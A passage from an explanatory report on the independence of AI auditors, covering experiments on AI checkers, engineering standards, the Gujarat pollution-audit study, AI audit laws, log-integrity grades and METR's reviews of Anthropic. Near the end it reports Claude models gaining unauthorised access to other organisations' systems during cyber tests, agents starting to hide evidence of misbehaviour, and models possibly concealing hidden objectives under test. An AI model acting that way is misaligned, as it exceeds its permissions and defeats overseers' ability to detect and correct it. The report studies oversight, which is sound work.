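The Claude auditor blocked programs less often. It flagged 3.3% of the correct programs, compared with 16.0% for the GPT auditor. When Dong counted every reported finding, including those the auditors considered minor, the order reversed. The Claude auditor had findings on 59.1% of the defective programs and 34.0% of the correct ones, compared with 34.5% and 19.3% for the GPT auditor.

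The two auditors also had different randomness settings. The system ran the Claude model at a temperature of 0, which makes its answers nearly the same each time, while the GPT model's answers varied. Repeated reading can add little if every reading gives the same answer. Between one reading and eight, the Claude auditor gained 3.0 points and the GPT auditor gained 19.3, widening the gap between them from 10.1 points to 26.4.

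The auditors are also different models, which might differ in skill regardless of who made them. A fair test would need programs and auditors from both vendors, with the same randomness and false-alarm rate. If each auditor did worse on its own vendor's programs, the vendor would be a plausible cause.

### Faults that the specification left open

The first three auditing models did not flag 57 of the defective programs in any of their readings. Two AI raters agreed that for 44 of these, the specification did not determine the answer the hidden tests expected. In those cases the auditor was working from the same unclear specification as the programmer, and another auditor would have been too.

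The figure of 44 is uncertain. One rater had written the rating rules and knew what result the researchers hoped for, and an earlier classification of the same programs had identified a different cause. A third model, answering a narrower question, put 38 of the 57 in the unclear group, but gave inconsistent answers on 4 of 11 repeated items. An unclear specification also doesn't always lead to a miss, since auditors eventually flagged 43 of the 68 programs with this problem.

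Dong then had a model add a sentence stating a missing rule to the specifications for 32 of the missed programs, and the auditor read the same code again. It correctly diagnosed 9 of the 32. It had diagnosed none of them before, and it diagnosed none when the added sentence was filler. In all nine cases, the new rule did not conflict with the hidden tests. The nine cases involved only five problems, so the evidence is limited, but it supports the advice to clarify the specification before adding more reviewers.

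### Agreement between records

Another of Dong's experiments shows what a deterministic check can add. Such a check is ordinary code that applies fixed rules and gives the same result every time. Dong built 74 small scientific reports, each with the program behind it, a run log and a results file, and made a faulty copy of each. In 49 copies, the documents contradicted one another. In the other 25, which Dong calls fabrications, the same wrong number appeared in the log, results file and report.

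A deterministic check that traced every reported number to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent reports and none of the 25 fabrications. It raised no false alarms. The AI auditor flagged 23 of the fabrications in four readings, 21 of them for a sound reason. It usually worked out the answer from the program, and in one case it found that a quantity reported as 1,000 should be 1.

Checks that don't use an AI model can also catch a consistent falsehood. Dong exposed all but four of the 74 faults by rerunning the programs and comparing their output with the reports. The tracing check missed the fabrications because it compared documents with other documents. The engineer's verifier has the same limit because it never reads the answers.

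The AI auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 supposedly clean reports. Eight of those flags were correct, because the reports Dong had built contained real defects, such as a wrong unit. The other four were mistakes. Anyone measuring an auditor's false-alarm rate should therefore check each flag before counting it as false.

On tables of scientific data, fixed rules and the AI auditor each caught faults the other missed. The rules flagged 92 of 140 faulty tables, the auditor flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. For example, the auditor detected that three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6. But it caught none of the tables with duplicated rows, which a short program can easily find.

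Dong's study itself relied on AI checkers. A Claude agent designed, ran and wrote up the experiments under Dong's direction, and GPT-6 Astra, one of the auditors under test, reviewed every report. No person rated anything. In 384 readings of one experiment, the auditor received the wrong program. The automated checks confirmed that the program was the same in every condition but did not detect that it was the wrong one. The agent discovered the error later while reading a rating sheet.

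### What the usual remedies leave shared

Developers who use AI checkers usually try to make them more independent in one of four ways.

| Remedy | What it separates | What can remain shared |
|---|---|---|
| A separate agent with its own context | The builder's conversation and reasoning | The model, its training and the specification |
| A model from another vendor | Some of the training, and any preference for the vendor's own output | Public training data, tools, hard cases and the specification |
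| A deterministic check | The judgement of a trained model | The data connector and the specification |
| Human review | The model's training and way of working | Hard cases, the specification, and the AI's opinion if the reviewer sees it first |

In *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production*, Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi (2026) describe how their company uses separate agents to write and test code. One agent, the builder, writes code from a detailed specification. Another writes tests from the same specification, with its own task queue and no access to the builder's conversation or reasoning. They call this "not formal independence", because the agents may still have the same blind spots. The separation does prevent the tester from simply adopting the builder's explanation. Similarly, Sion and April found that fresh verifiers caught more planted faults than the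 builder's own tests did.

In the company's payments project, the code passed the tests after two rounds. People later found that the final invoice ignored deposits customers had paid outside the card system and applied discounts incorrectly. The specification covered neither case, so nothing prompted either agent to check them. Giving one model several roles, such as security reviewer and product reviewer, can lead it to check more of the work, but Sengupta and colleagues do not count that as independence either.

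*Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists six things that two AI models can share: training data, ancestry, training procedure, tools and prompts, method of checking, and the standard they check against. Using a checker from a different vendor changes the training procedure and perhaps the ancestry, but vendors train on much of the same public text and code.

The paper proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's faults by its miss rate on faults from an unrelated source. If the checker misses 40% of the builder's faults and 20% of the others, the ratio is 2, and the two models' failures overlap. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. The two sets of faults need to be about equally hard to detect, because a checker will also miss more of the builder's faults if they are subtler. The measurement needs to be repeated whenever either vendor updates its model.

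A deterministic check, meaning a program that applies fixed rules, has no training data to share with the system. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it can still share the data path, which for the company means the storage client in the inventory. If an AI model writes the rules, the rules reflect that model's interpretation of the specification even when ordinary code runs them, so someone other than the builder's model should decide the rules.

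Human reviewers bring different training and habits to the work, and the owner of the requirement can settle what it was supposed to mean. But they can easily lose their independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. It also cites research in which people relied less on a machine's answer when they had to form their own judgement before seeing it.

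The company's reviewers should therefore work without seeing the scorer's labels, as with the hidden reference set, and their sample must include answers that the scorer labeled harmless. If the scorer found only 30 of 90 harmful answers, the other 60 are among the 9,970 it labeled harmless. A random sample of 500 of those 9,970 would contain about three harmful answers on average, with roughly a 95% chance of at least one. A sample of that size would probably reveal that the scorer misses harmful answers, but a good estimate of how many would take a larger one.

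## Checking who appoints, pays and directs the auditor

If the company's own reviewers find harmful answers that the scorer missed, a manager can call the sample too small or leave the result out of the announcement. An outside organisation can prevent this if its contract and income leave it free to act, but a second author, a second language or a model from another vendor cannot.

Such an organisation can decide what to check. The engineer's verifier only counts labels, but an outside firm could ask why staff picked those particular 10,000 requests. The firm can also report a bad result to people the company would rather not tell. If the company refuses to hand over the full log, the firm can decline to give a favourable opinion, whereas a program will calculate a rate from whatever part it receives.

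### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Engineers worked out what this freedom requires long before anyone audited an AI model. A National Academies report calls independence the "most misunderstood" feature of independent verification and validation, and describes it as a team's freedom to work without interference or restraint. IEEE 1012, the engineering profession's standard for verification and validation, divides it into three parts:

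- **Technical independence.** The checkers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. If they have to share a tool with the developers, such as a compiler, they first test it for errors that could hide faults in the system.
- **Managerial independence.** An organisation separate from the developer directs the check. It decides what to examine and how, and it can report its findings without the developer's prior approval.
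- **Financial independence.** Someone outside the development organisation controls the budget, so the developer cannot end an unwelcome inquiry by cutting off the money.

Besides separate code, the technical part includes a fresh reading of the problem and a check on shared tools. However, the contents list of IEEE (2012) places the whole definition in an annex marked "informative", which means it is advisory rather than binding. IEEE (2025) has since replaced that edition.

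Financial independence depends on who controls the money, who may not be the one paying. Virginia Tech's *Independent Verification & Validation (IV&V)* requires an outside check of the university's riskiest computing projects and makes the organisation developing the system pay the full cost. This arrangement could still meet the IEEE definition if someone else controlled the budget and the developers could not reduce it.

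NASA has run an independent verification programme since 1993, after inquiries that followed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Its staff of about 270 work under the agency's safety office rather than the missions they check, so they are independent of each mission but not of NASA. They report their conclusions to the project team and other stakeholders, according to NASA's software handbook. An AI developer could copy this by having checkers report to its board. That would protect them from the engineers' managers, but the public would still depend on the company to publish their findings.

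IEC 61508 is the international standard for electronic safety systems, such as emergency shutdowns in chemical plants. It grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4 by how much they must reduce risk, and requires assessors to be more independent at higher levels. Level 1 requires at least an independent person, level 2 an independent person or department, level 3 an independent department or organisation, and level 4 an independent organisation. At levels 2 and 3, the stricter choice applies if the design is unusually new or complex, or if the developers have little experience of similar designs. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which apply a graded approach to AI audits.

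### The Gujarat experiment

These standards are based on the assumption that an auditor's freedom affects what the auditor reports. The best test of this is *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which studied plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that must file a yearly pollution audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

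The state already had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed a false report. Even so, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000.

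The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For 240 of them nothing changed. The researchers chose the other 233 at random and changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, so the plant had no say over the fee.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days after the audit.
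4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those of the colleges. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also visited a sample of the plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know that anyone might check them. Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of these false readings were just below it, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors under the old system understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, and the new system reduced that understatement by 50% to 70%.

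Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties once the regulator had accurate readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, so better auditors do not explain it. The same firm reported more truthfully when the plant neither chose nor paid it and somebody might repeat its readings. A buyer who checks an auditor's reputation but ignores the terms of its contract therefore misses much of the problem.

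The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got all four together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change supports the others. Without repeat readings, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor for a good report. If plants could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would still attract business. And randomly assigning auditors achieves little if the fee is too low to cover the work. They also have some evidence, though not from a randomized comparison, that the accuracy bonus itself helped. The experiment therefore gives no grounds for expecting an 80% drop from the central pool alone.

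### What carries over to AI

In both industries, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to please the client. Repeat readings also work for AI safety claims that someone can measure again. In the invented example, a second team could send a random 2,000 of the 10,000 requests to the model and have people label the answers. A judgement such as "the safeguards are adequate" is much harder to repeat, because no instrument measures adequacy.

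The colleges and the auditors used the same technology and standard procedures. If the standard method had read 10% too low, both sets of readings would have been 10% too low, and comparing them would not have revealed the error. So the experiment tested whether the auditors were honest but could not test whether the method was accurate. An honest AI auditor with no ties to the developer can still make a common-cause error if both use the same faulty scorer.

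Gujarat also had many more audit firms, 42 in the first year and 34 in the second. With only a handful of big AI developers and not many more qualified assessors, random assignment would soon send the same assessor back to the same developer. Gujarat's regulator could also order plants closed or cut off their electricity. An accurate report about an AI model may not change much if nobody has the power to act on it.

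### How developers choose and pay outside assessors

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, mostly choose their own assessors. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's terms for assessors in unusual detail and includes excerpts from its contracts. Comparing these terms with the IEEE definition makes them easier to judge.

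**Direction.** In what OpenAI calls independent evaluations, outside teams use their own methods to study a question about the model, while in a methodology review they comment on tests that OpenAI has run. OpenAI chose a review for its open-weight model gpt-oss because the tests required retraining the model on a scale that few outsiders could manage. It then decided which recommendations to adopt and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. Such a review can find a flaw in the method, but the reviewers do not produce their own result.

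Assessors have received early versions of models and versions with fewer safeguards, and in some cases they have also seen the model's written reasoning. OpenAI decides which evaluations call for this deeper access.

**Payment.** OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. No payment depends on the results, which removes the most direct incentive to report favorable ones. But OpenAI still decides whom to invite next time, so assessors have the incentive that mattered in Gujarat, to please the company that chooses them.

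**Publication.** Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy before approving it. One contract excerpt treats everything an assessor discovers by using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI can therefore withhold a finding before release, when it matters most. Several assessors have published reports after this review, including METR, a non-profit that has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. These reports are evidence that OpenAI often gives approval, but readers don't know how many others went unpublished. The IEEE's definition of managerial independence rules out prior approval by the developer.

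Assessors describe the pressure themselves. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, says she has heard from evaluators that they have to be careful if they want the companies to let them back in (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). Neither statement shows that an assessor softened a particular finding, and an assessor who had done so would be unlikely to say so in public.

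In September 2026 more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their conflicts of interest. They also want companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool. Anthropic has endorsed her proposal, which corresponds to one of the four changes in Gujarat.

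Anyone judging an audit can ask to see the contract. It should show who can end the engagement, who has to approve the report and whether the auditor may say publicly that it withdrew. Anything else the auditor receives from the developer also matters, including other income and free use of the developer's models.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act lets many providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, check their own systems for compliance. Where the Act requires an outside body to do the check, that body must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The Act does allow the body to use AI systems it has assessed if it needs them for its operations.

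The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, but not to hire outsiders to do it. The general-purpose AI code of practice, which developers can sign to show compliance, also requires independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. Since August 2026 the European Commission can also evaluate these models itself or appoint experts who are independent of AI providers, so that the developer does not choose its examiner.

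ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) covers bodies that certify AI management systems, meaning the way a company organises its AI work. This certification does not cover how any model behaves. The standard builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management-system certifiers, which bars them from selling management-system advice and treats payment by the client as a threat to their impartiality.

The United States has no federal audit requirement, but two states passed audit laws in 2026. Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of big developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement starts in January 2028 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Under the independence condition described in McDermott's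 *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, neither side may have a financial interest in the other beyond the fee, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer still hires the auditor. The audit covers compliance with the law, including the developer's own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

California regulates the auditors but does not yet require audits. Its SB 813 (reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations". These organizations may charge market-rate fees to the companies they assess. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

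A companion law, AB 1405, bars unregistered auditors starting in 2029. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the developer for the subject of the audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), but the final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are taking part in the audit.

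The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further, requiring developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, describing any limit on its access. The bill was pending in a House committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

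The table shows what each text requires of the auditor and whether it covers code, tools or AI models that the auditor and the developer share.

| Rule | Independence condition | Who picks the auditor | Shared code, tools or models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, outside bodies for high-risk systems | No ties to the provider, its competitors or others with an economic interest | The provider | The body may use systems it has assessed |
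| EU general-purpose AI code | No financial, operational or management dependence on the developer | The developer | No rule |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1, the basis of 42006 | Impartiality, and no management-system consultancy | The company seeking a certificate | No rule |
| Illinois act | No financial interest beyond the fee, which cannot depend on the result | The developer | No rule |
| California SB 813 | No operational or management dependence, and no fee tied to the result | Whoever commissions the audit | No rule, but applicants must list their methods and technologies |
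| California AB 1405 | No interest likely to impair objectivity, and no review of the auditor's own work | Whoever commissions the audit | Only the auditor's own earlier work |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Demonstrated independence from the AI industry | The developer, from a list of licence holders | No rule, but applicants must list their methods and technologies |

An auditor could meet nearly every condition in the table and still ask the developer's own model to label the answers. A regulator might decide that this counts as "operational dependence", or as a failure of independence from the AI industry, but both texts leave this open. The lists of methods that California and the federal bill call for would at least let an official notice that an auditor relies on the developer's model. IEEE 1012 is stricter than any of the laws, because its definition of technical independence covers tools.

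Governments can also test models themselves, which takes the choice of examiner away from the developer. New York launched a state programme in 2026, with more than 80 scientists and a publicly backed computing centre. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly. The researchers choose their own questions and do not depend on the companies for money, but they have less access than the assessors OpenAI invites.

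California may soon change its approach. In November 2026 a state report recommended compulsory verification by licensed organisations, which would give their unredacted findings to regulators. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the report is not binding until the legislature acts. According to CalMatters, the report also recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. This was the first of the changes tested in Gujarat, and none of the laws in the table includes it.

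### Do outsiders know enough?

In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue for licensed verifiers but concede that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies. They argue that METR, Apollo Research, cybersecurity firms and the big audit firms already have much of what is needed, and that requiring audits would attract more people to the field. Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for this system.

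Access matters at least as much as talent. An outsider who can question the engineers and read their records will close much of the gap with insiders, and can still reach a separate conclusion. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists information security risks, expense and damage to a company's reputation as drawbacks, and suggests that practices from other industries can reduce them. An auditor with a copy of a valuable model is one more target for thieves, but security precautions can also get in the way of the audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version of the bill from May, let developers stop auditors from taking notes or copies. An auditor under that restriction would struggle to recompute a result or defend it later.

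### Are there enough qualified auditors?

A full audit may need specialists in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety, according to guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and colleagues. Few organisations employ all of these specialists. BSA, the software industry's trade association, objects that SB 813 sets few objective minimum qualifications for auditors and leaves most of them to a state agency. If officials then set low requirements to get enough auditors, buyers will learn little about an auditor's competence from a state designation.

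The federal bill allows for a shortage of verifiers. The duty to retain one would begin a year after the government first licensed a verifier that could take on a client. Verifiers could subcontract specialist work but would stay responsible for it, and a government watchdog would report every year on how many verifiers exist and how independent they are. The Gujarat experiment is also somewhat encouraging, because more auditors applied for its better-paid, randomly assigned work than it could use. But those auditors already had the skills. Higher fees can draw qualified people away from other work fairly quickly, while training new ones takes longer.

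A shortage of auditors also weakens their independence. If only three firms can test a model for help with biological weapons and a big developer falls out with one of them, the developer has only two left to choose from, and the firm may lose most of its income. Paying auditors from a common pool would protect the firm's income but would not increase the number of firms able to do the tests.

### Would developers pick the most lenient verifier?

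Licensing would create a market for verification, which Freedman and Hadfield welcome. But verifiers might compete for clients by being easy on them. Siegel-Singh compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. The Gujarat auditors were also easy on their clients, even though the regulator could strike them off.

Fathom answers that the government could revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in practice. Under the federal bill, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved did not keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so losing the licence would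 be the main penalty for careless work.

That threat is weak if failures are rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a lenient verifier's client has a model fail badly enough for everyone to notice. Over five years, the chance that this exposes the verifier is about 10%. Suppose instead that the verifier reports ten false results and a government team repeats a random 20% of its tests. The chance that the team repeats at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The federal bill would let officials order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, but it sets no minimum number. Repeating a fixed share of tests without warning, as in Gujarat, would discourage leniency more than the threat of losing a licence after a disaster.

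## Checking where the evidence came from and what it leaves out

Suppose a regulator appoints an outside firm to check the 0.3% figure, pays it from public money and lets it publish whatever it finds. The firm writes its own counting program from the specification. Suppose also that the scorer labelled every answer in the log correctly. The firm finds 30 harmful answers among 10,000 and confirms the company's figure, but the figure is still wrong.

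Staff had in fact sent 10,500 requests. The model took too long to answer 500 of them, and the company's logging program writes a line only when an answer is complete, so those 500 never entered the log and no recount of it can reveal them. When somebody reruns them with a longer time limit, 100 produce harmful answers. That brings the rate to 130 in 10,500, or 1.24%, about four times the published one.

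The requests that timed out may differ from the rest. A refusal takes a sentence or two, but detailed harmful instructions can run to pages, so a time limit tends to remove harmful answers. This is why 20% of the timed-out requests could produce harm even though only 0.3% of the rest did.

Nobody lied in this example, but a company that wanted to mislead the firm could write the same false figure into every record, as in the fabricated reports that all passed the tracing check in Dong's study. The firm therefore has to ask whether anyone could have changed or invented the records and, separately, whether the records cover everything that happened.

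### Four levels of evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade records from 0 to 3 according to whose tampering an auditor could detect. The higher grades depend on hashes (the file fingerprints described earlier), digital signatures and attestation. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file, but anyone can check with the matching public key. Attestation is a signed statement from a processor about which program and settings it is running.

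| Grade | Evidence | Tampering that becomes detectable | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own account, such as an AI agent's summary of its work | None | Anyone, including the system, can change or invent the account |
| 1 | Provider logs, kept by the company that runs the system | The system changes its own record | The company or its hosting firm can rewrite the log |
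| 2 | Signed logs with an outside witness | The company or its hosting firm changes the log after the witness has received its hash | The company can invent records before it signs them |
| 3 | Records produced inside attested hardware | The company invents records | An attacker who breaks the hardware's protection, or its manufacturer, can forge the attestation |

The step from grade 0 to grade 1 matters most for AI agents that could access their own records. METR warned in October 2026 that such systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said that developers should protect the tools that record misbehaviour as carefully as any other critical security system. But grade 1 relies on a log kept by the provider, so it gives no protection against the provider when that company is the one under examination, as in the example.

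A grade 2 log could work like this for the company:

1. As each answer arrives, the logging program signs it and adds its hash to the log.
2. Every hour, the program combines all the hashes into a single one, called the root, and sends the root to an outside witness.
3. Months later, the auditor recomputes the root from the log and compares it with the witness's copy. If a manager has deleted ten harmful answers in the meantime, the two will differ.

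The witness receives only a hash, so it never sees the answers. If the company sends just one hash, at the end of the test, it could have edited the log at any point before then.

The company could still invent answers and sign those. Grade 3 prevents this by using an enclave, a sealed part of a processor meant to keep out even the machine's owner, to run the program that sends the requests and saves the answers. The auditor compares the attestation with the hash of code they have already inspected, and confirms that the signing key belongs to that code.

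Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that attestation proves which code and settings ran but not that they behaved correctly, and that enclaves have a history of security flaws. They also mention a package of safety rules that shipped with most of them silently unloaded. Attestation alone would not have caught this.

Whether grade 3 is worthwhile depends on whom the auditor suspects. Ghanem and Al-Bander modelled an audit of an AI agent that checks purchase invoices, with four kinds of fault. An auditor appointed by a regulator and using an unrelated model still missed every case in which an operator rewrote the log, if the auditor had only provider logs to read. That result follows from their assumption that such a rewrite leaves no trace, not from a measurement. Grade 3 was not needed to detect any of the four faults, but when they added a fifth, invented records, every arrangement below grade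 3 missed it.

An auditor can often avoid the problem with less work by sending the requests itself and keeping the answers. The company then cannot edit them, although it could connect the auditor to a more cautious model than its customers use. The auditor can make that riskier for the company by also sending some of the requests through an ordinary customer account and comparing the answers.

### Complete records

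All four grades concern the integrity of a record, meaning whether anyone has changed or invented it, and not its completeness. The company could sign its log of 10,000 answers, have it witnessed and produce it in attested hardware, and the log would still be missing 500 requests.

Joel Hillier of Certisyn, who found the error in AIREP's reference answers, applied the grades to Certisyn's own register of 3,413 public web addresses, which its software had read 4,734 times. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, who report the figures, Hillier had to exclude 82 addresses because the software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, it had received exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it would accept. In the other eight, it had cut off a compressed page at that limit, and the part it kept expanded to more than the limit. As with any truncated file, the hash of such a reading is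 still correct, even though part of the page may be missing.

Hillier also found 298 pages whose hashes had changed between readings, and 294 of them had stayed the same length. Software that compared only lengths would have missed nearly 99% of the changes. A matching line count is similarly weak evidence that an AI company's log is unaltered, because a 10,000-line log still has 10,000 lines after someone replaces 20 harmful answers with harmless ones. Hillier was assessing Certisyn's own system, and other systems may have many more gaps or far fewer.

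Ghanem and Al-Bander take from Hillier a simple remedy. Every record that a conclusion depends on should declare three facts:

1. Whether the observation completed.
2. Which population the record came from.
3. What the record excludes, with a reason for each kind of exclusion.

The company might state that the population was the 10,500 requests in a named file, and that it excluded 500 of them because no complete answer had arrived by the time the run ended. A reader could then work out the lowest and highest possible rates of harmful answers without rerunning anything. If none of the missing answers was harmful, the rate is 30 in 10,500, or 0.29%. If all of them were, it is 530 in 10,500, or 5.05%. The published 0.3% is close to the most favourable value in that range.

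Ghanem and Al-Bander would let a record without a declaration support conclusions only about the part that somebody observed. The company could say that 30 of its 10,000 logged answers were harmful, but not that the model's rate of harmful answers was 0.3%.

The company makes the declaration itself, so the auditor should compare it with a count from another source. The file of requests has 10,500 lines, and the server that runs the model probably meters its use for billing. If every request gets a serial number before it is sent, the auditor can match requests to log entries and ask about each gap. A meter run by another firm is better evidence than the company's own, since the same fault or the same person could affect both of the company's records.

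Anthropic's 2026 review of its cybersecurity tests was incomplete in this way. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during the tests. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed some transcripts. Staff found these in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

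Rereading all 141,000 transcripts would not have revealed the fourth incident, even though no one had tampered with them. METR did not discover it, but preparing records for an outsider brought it to light. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It is much better evidence than the original search, though Claude was reviewing the behaviour of its own model family.

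### What METR saw at Anthropic

Most outside assessors can examine only what the developer agrees to show them. METR's three publications on Anthropic in October and November 2026 show what they can still add. All three address questions in the partly redacted *Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic published in August.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the argument that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed no conclusions before publication.

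Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They considered the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was worse than outsiders would suppose, which a reader of the public report could not have concluded.

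METR had much more access for its November work on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

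In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with the internal report that METR read. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. The internal report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the internal figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out most of this uncertainty,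 and only someone with the internal report could notice the omission.

By October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said its figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

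In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model sped up their own work by around twelve times. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR also used outside data to test Anthropic's figures. Based on scores for Anthropic's models alone, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR couldn't determine which was right with the access it had.

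Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot repeat most of the work, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other developers go faster.

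METR had, however, secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a list of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anyone who hires an assessor should insist on this term, because readers can discount a conclusion appropriately only if they know how much of the best evidence is missing.

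Even with this access, METR depended on records that Anthropic had made. It could question staff and look for inconsistencies, but if a whole category of records had been missing, as with the cybersecurity transcripts, METR might not have known to ask for them.

### Can testing show that a model has no hidden objective?

Some safety claims would remain hard to check even with a complete and genuine log. In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argued this about claims that a model lacks some hidden property, such as a secret objective or a tendency to deceive. Their argument goes as follows:

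1. Behavioural tests record only what a model does during the tests.
2. A model with a hidden objective might conceal it whenever it is under test.
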